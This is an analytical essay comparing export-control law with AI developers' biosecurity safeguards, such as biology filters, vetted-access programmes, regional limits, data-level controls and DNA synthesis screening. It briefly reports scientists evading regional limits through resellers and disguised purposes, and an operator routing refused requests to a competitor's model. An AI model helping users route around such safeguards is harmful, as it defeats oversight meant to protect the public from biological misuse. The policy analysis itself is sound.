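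Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording fits the history of weapons programmes better, since a shortage of expertise held them back. A sceptic could fairly reply that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models were approaching it.

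The premise therefore still holds, although it is uncertain how much of the bottleneck AI removes. A developer can justify some caution without a precise estimate, but needs one to decide how many legitimate users to inconvenience.

### Sorting help by activity

Biologists sorted dangerous work by activity long before AI companies did. In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or let it evade detection (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). Because the list described what an experiment would do and named no organisms, it did not need updating when virus taxonomy changed.

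AI developers use a similar approach when they test models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes an industry-funded set of about 1,000 test questions on bacterial threats, organised by the sequence of steps leading to an attack. Developers can then see which step a model helps with most.

The restrictions that users meet in practice are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes earlier filters that aimed to block only a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic then launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because it judged the model much more dangerous and had not finished refining the filter. In August 2026 it relaxed the filter, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology-related requests were diverted to a less capable model, Opus 5. Fable 5 now explains laboratory results,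 symptoms and textbook biology, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

This partition is only partly by type of task, because virology and toxicology are subjects, while molecular design is an activity. The diversion usefully adds to the export precedent. An exporter without a licence has to withhold the controlled know-how, but Anthropic can give a cautious, lower-quality answer.

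OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the activities permitted for approved organisations, including vaccine and diagnostic development, public-health work, genomics, laboratory support and supervised teaching. An approved organisation may use the programme only for the activities in its application. The listed categories describe the purpose of the work more than the work itself. For example, "vaccine development" could include growing a pathogen, modifying it and producing it in bulk.

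That overlap is the basis of the main objection to sorting by activity. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so no list of activities can separate them from a weapons programme. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that keyword filters and other content restrictions suit biology badly, and proposes checking users' identity instead. A list of activities can't reveal intent, but developers can still use one to pick out the few activities for which they should find out who is asking, and leave the rest alone. Export lists are used the same way, to identify sales that an official should review.

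A more practical difficulty is that a filter built for known weapons will miss new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two toxin research projects that its biology filter did little to impede. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these users were scientists working on novel compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm.

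### Six requests

Suppose a user in Brazil who is under no suspicion asks an American chatbot for six kinds of help with a bacterium or virus on the control list. Suppose also that the chatbot's answer counts as an export, which no agency has confirmed. A simple rule based on the type of task might allow everyone to get help with understanding, operating equipment and making things safe, but allow only vetted users to get help with growing, mass-producing or redesigning an organism.

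| Request | EAR, if the answer is public | EAR, if the answer is unpublished | Task-type partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published finding | Free | Does not arise | Everyone |
| Run standard equipment | Free | Normally free | Everyone |
| Troubleshoot growth of the agent | Free | Licence if the advice is peculiar to the agent | Vetted users |
| Scale up production | Free | Licence if the advice is peculiar to the agent | Vetted users |
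| Design a modification | Free | Licence, or ITAR approval if the result would be a weaponised agent | Vetted users |
| Dispose of the agent | Free | Licence if the method is peculiar to the agent | Everyone |

The two systems differ most on answers that are already public. If a journal has published a way to scale up production, the EAR allow the chatbot to share it with anyone. The partition reserves the same answer for vetted users, because it is equally useful whether or not a journal has published it.

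The export rules and the partition also differ on general techniques. The export rules don't restrict an unpublished technique that improves the growth of almost any bacterium, because it is not "required" technology for a listed bacterium. Under the partition, the user would have to pass a check to get it.

The export rules are stricter than the partition only on disposal. Under the partition, anyone can have even an unpublished disposal method, because safely destroying a dangerous culture protects other people. That is the better result, although a developer might still hesitate to help a user who wanted to destroy an entire stock secretly.

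BIS and the partition both allow lessons in operating equipment, but this agreement is partly a coincidence. BIS allows them because of its six-element test for "use", whereas the partition allows them because running a fermenter is an ordinary skill. Their agreement about published findings could easily break down, because the EAR lets a chatbot explain a published paper in any depth, while the partition allows this only until the explanation becomes instructions for the user's own culture.

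If the user were an American in Boston, every entry on the export side of the table would be "free", because telling an American something inside the United States is not an export. The partition would stay the same, which is probably its greatest advantage, since a lone poisoner is as likely as anyone else to be a citizen.

The partition's greatest weakness is that it ignores the organism. Applied strictly, it would make every brewer and insulin manufacturer pass a check before asking about production. The developer therefore needs a second test for the organism, based on either a list of names or a judgement about the harm it could do, and will face the problems that export officials have had with both approaches. The developer also needs a rule that overrides the partition when the user's intentions are known. If the user says the work is for a weapon, section 744.6 would forbid the American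 company from helping with any of the six tasks, including disposal, without a licence, and a sensible developer would refuse them all.

### Public information and the AI tutor

Exempting published information from export controls made sense partly because finding and combining it took effort. An AI tutor can do much of that work on request. Restricting only unpublished know-how may therefore protect very little, because the tutor can turn published papers into a fair substitute for it.

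In mid-2025, AI was not a very good tutor. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who had AI requested their first materials sooner than those who didn't, but their requests were correct only about as often, partly because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents. Later models presumably make fewer such mistakes, so the objection gets stronger with each release.

The 144 people who did not finish are evidence against one possible defense of the exemption, that refusing to tutor is futile because the user can still read the papers. If access to the papers were as good as help in using them, far more people would have succeeded.

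A better reply separates the information from the service. Anyone may publish, read or quote a journal article, and a model may report the article's findings. Choosing among methods for a particular user's project and diagnosing that user's failures are services, even when every fact involved is published. Export law already makes this distinction, since the ITAR's controls on defense services and section 744.6 can both apply to help that draws only on public information. But those rules require a military item or customer, or knowledge of a weapons purpose. An AI developer would be extending the distinction to strangers whose purpose it doesn't know, which goes well beyond the precedent.

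Extending the precedent to AI help would disadvantage some students. A doctoral student with a good supervisor can get the same help in person, but a student at a poorly funded university may have only the chatbot. Limiting the restrictions to a few late-stage activities reduces this harm, and diverting requests to a weaker model reduces it further. Determined users may also go elsewhere. One operator in Anthropic's September report built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The Australia Group's no-undercut policy is meant to stop buyers from shopping around like this, but AI companies do not appear to have publicly made each other a comparable promise.

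The premise that public information can stay unrestricted therefore holds only if developers treat tailored help with that information separately. The export rules give them a principle for doing so but no tested boundary.

### Knowing who is asking

Export officials review a named buyer, but an AI developer may know little more about an ordinary chatbot user than an email address. Developers have therefore begun to build separate programmes for scientists they can identify.

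Under OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, an organisation must prove its identity and show that its research fits its institutional mission. It must also have controls against misuse by insiders, name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences, OpenAI's *Request access* also requires a clear public benefit and a check of the applicant's government ID. Approved organisations may give access only to individuals with a defined need. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks help with weaponisation.

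Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In August 2026, its Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several models with looser biology safeguards.

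These arrangements resemble a multi-year export licence with a technology control plan attached. The developer checks the institution once, and the institution then controls which of its staff get access. This is much more workable than asking every user for a passport, and it also addresses trusted insiders, whom the deemed-export rule ignores if they have the right nationality.

Access still depends partly on location. Anthropic's terms bar use from a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, according to NBC News as quoted by Common Dreams. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, only companies in the United States could apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI later opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, as Tarre (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. But OpenAI's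 *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate academic plan only for laboratories at American universities. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations after the government lifted its June order, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. A virologist at a Brazilian university would therefore be denied some of this access because of her location, whatever her qualifications or project.

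Anthropic's September report is the best evidence of how well the limits work. It describes five cases in which researchers evaded the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for dual-use biology. Some reached the models through resellers, and some also disguised the purpose of their research. After Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the operator returned within days. The company stressed that these were working scientists and did not assert that any of them intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

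The biology filter did better than the regional limits. In one case it blocked the most worrying requests, and in another it left the researcher using weak models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. The regional limits seem to have worked mainly against people willing to obey them. But all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement that the research was worrying.

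Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support part of that conclusion. Filters could not detect the scientists' intentions, and checks on accounts and institutions would at least have given the company more information. But several of the scientists were typical of the applicants a vetting programme would receive, with laboratories, grants and plausible medical aims. An approved customer could also resell its access, so the developer would have to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

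Even an honest applicant cannot always describe a project reliably. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A researcher in that position could pass an identity check and sincerely give a false description of the project.

Vetting can establish that someone is a scientist with an employer who will answer for them. It screens out impulsive amateurs and gives investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong. It is much weaker against a state programme, where the AI developer needs the kind of warning that exporters sometimes receive from intelligence agencies.

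### Who decides the borderline cases?

An exporter who cannot classify an item can ask BIS. The answer may take months, but it comes from an official whose agency is accountable to Congress and auditors. When someone asks Fable 5 a borderline question, a classifier decides almost at once. Anthropic's staff wrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, so people are responsible for the policy, but nobody reviews the individual question before the model answers. Anthropic accepts that some harmless requests will fall within a safety margin and go to the weaker model.

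For vetted organisations, the developer makes the final decision on access. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access whenever it considers this necessary, "in its sole discretion", and provide no appeal. A company needs to act quickly when it suspects misuse. But it loses money by refusing legitimate customers and risks bad publicity by helping a malicious one, and neither pressure reliably leads to the right decision in a doubtful case.

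No federal law gives any agency broad authority over AI in the biological sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, proposed that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and be accountable to a government agency. Until a system like that exists, each developer writes its own rules on help with biology, applies them and hears complaints about them.

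Experience with scientific journals suggests that naming a reviewer is not enough. After adopting guidelines in 2003, the American Society for Microbiology sent only three of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of its 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason. Dangerous papers may be very rare, but Rappert also considers whether reviewers find little of concern because of how they identify and assess risks. Under the guidelines, reviewers had to weigh future harms against future benefits, with no explanation of how to do so.

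An AI developer could improve on export controls fairly cheaply by letting a scientist contest a diversion, having a named specialist answer within a fixed time, and publishing the number of complaints and reversals. Anthropic's figure of an 85% reduction in diversions from its August update doesn't show how many of the remaining diversions affect legitimate work. Without such figures, outsiders will be unable to judge the restrictions, just as they are unable to judge export controls on know-how.

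### Controlling the data instead

Judging millions of separate requests is so hard that some researchers would rather limit what models can learn. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created pathogen data, based on what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
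| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains |

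Data at the lowest level would stay unrestricted. For the most sensitive data, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they could run their own programs but take out only checked results. If they trained a model on high-hazard data there, they could not take out its weights.

Some evidence suggests that this would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. But when researchers who also worked on the proposal trained Evo 2 further on data from viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting them. Withholding data can therefore limit a model only as long as nobody else can get the data and add them later, so the proposal concentrates on data that nobody has released yet.

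The proposal avoids two of the difficulties with AI tutors. Officials would vet a modest number of data users at institutions instead of everyone who uses a chatbot, and they would not need to decide when help with public information becomes a service. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, a quick release that laboratories lacked in 2020.

The proposal would not cover most of the six requests, however, because it concerns specialised data about viruses, and advice on growing an organism or scaling up production comes largely from papers and manuals. It would mainly weaken the help a model can give with designing a modification. Even for this, the proposal acknowledges that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalise from such limited data.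 The definitions also depend on what someone could "reasonably" anticipate a model learning from the data. Scientists objected to a similar test when the State Department revised its controls on weaponised agents in 2016, and predicting what a model will learn is probably harder than predicting what a mutation will do.

### Controlling the laboratory step

The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research takes the opposite approach and does not restrict purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function, even if the idea came from a computer.

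Under this policy, a scientist could ask an AI system to help design a modified virus without restriction. The policy would apply only once the scientist planned to make the virus. The task-type partition would have required a check before the AI system gave its first answer. The policy's approach is easier to defend for a design that may never work, since someone still has to build and test it. It also fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose participants had plenty of information but failed in the laboratory.

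The exception for entities of concern resembles an export control, because the same computation becomes restricted when such an entity takes part. Both depend on knowing who is involved, so neither can do much about people who conceal it, as the researchers in Anthropic's September cases did by hiding where they were.

Waiting for the laboratory step is reasonable for scientists whose institutions review their plans. But a terrorist will not submit a plan, and a dangerous design cannot be taken back once an AI system has provided it. The government therefore needs another check before a design becomes a physical organism, and the obvious place for it is the sale of synthetic DNA.

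On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy that requires everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify the customer and the sequence. Buyers without federal funding have no such obligation, and the policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Earlier in the year, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers had asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Unlike a chatbot company, a DNA supplier knows exactly what the customer ordered, has the customer's address, and can hold the parcel while someone checks the order.
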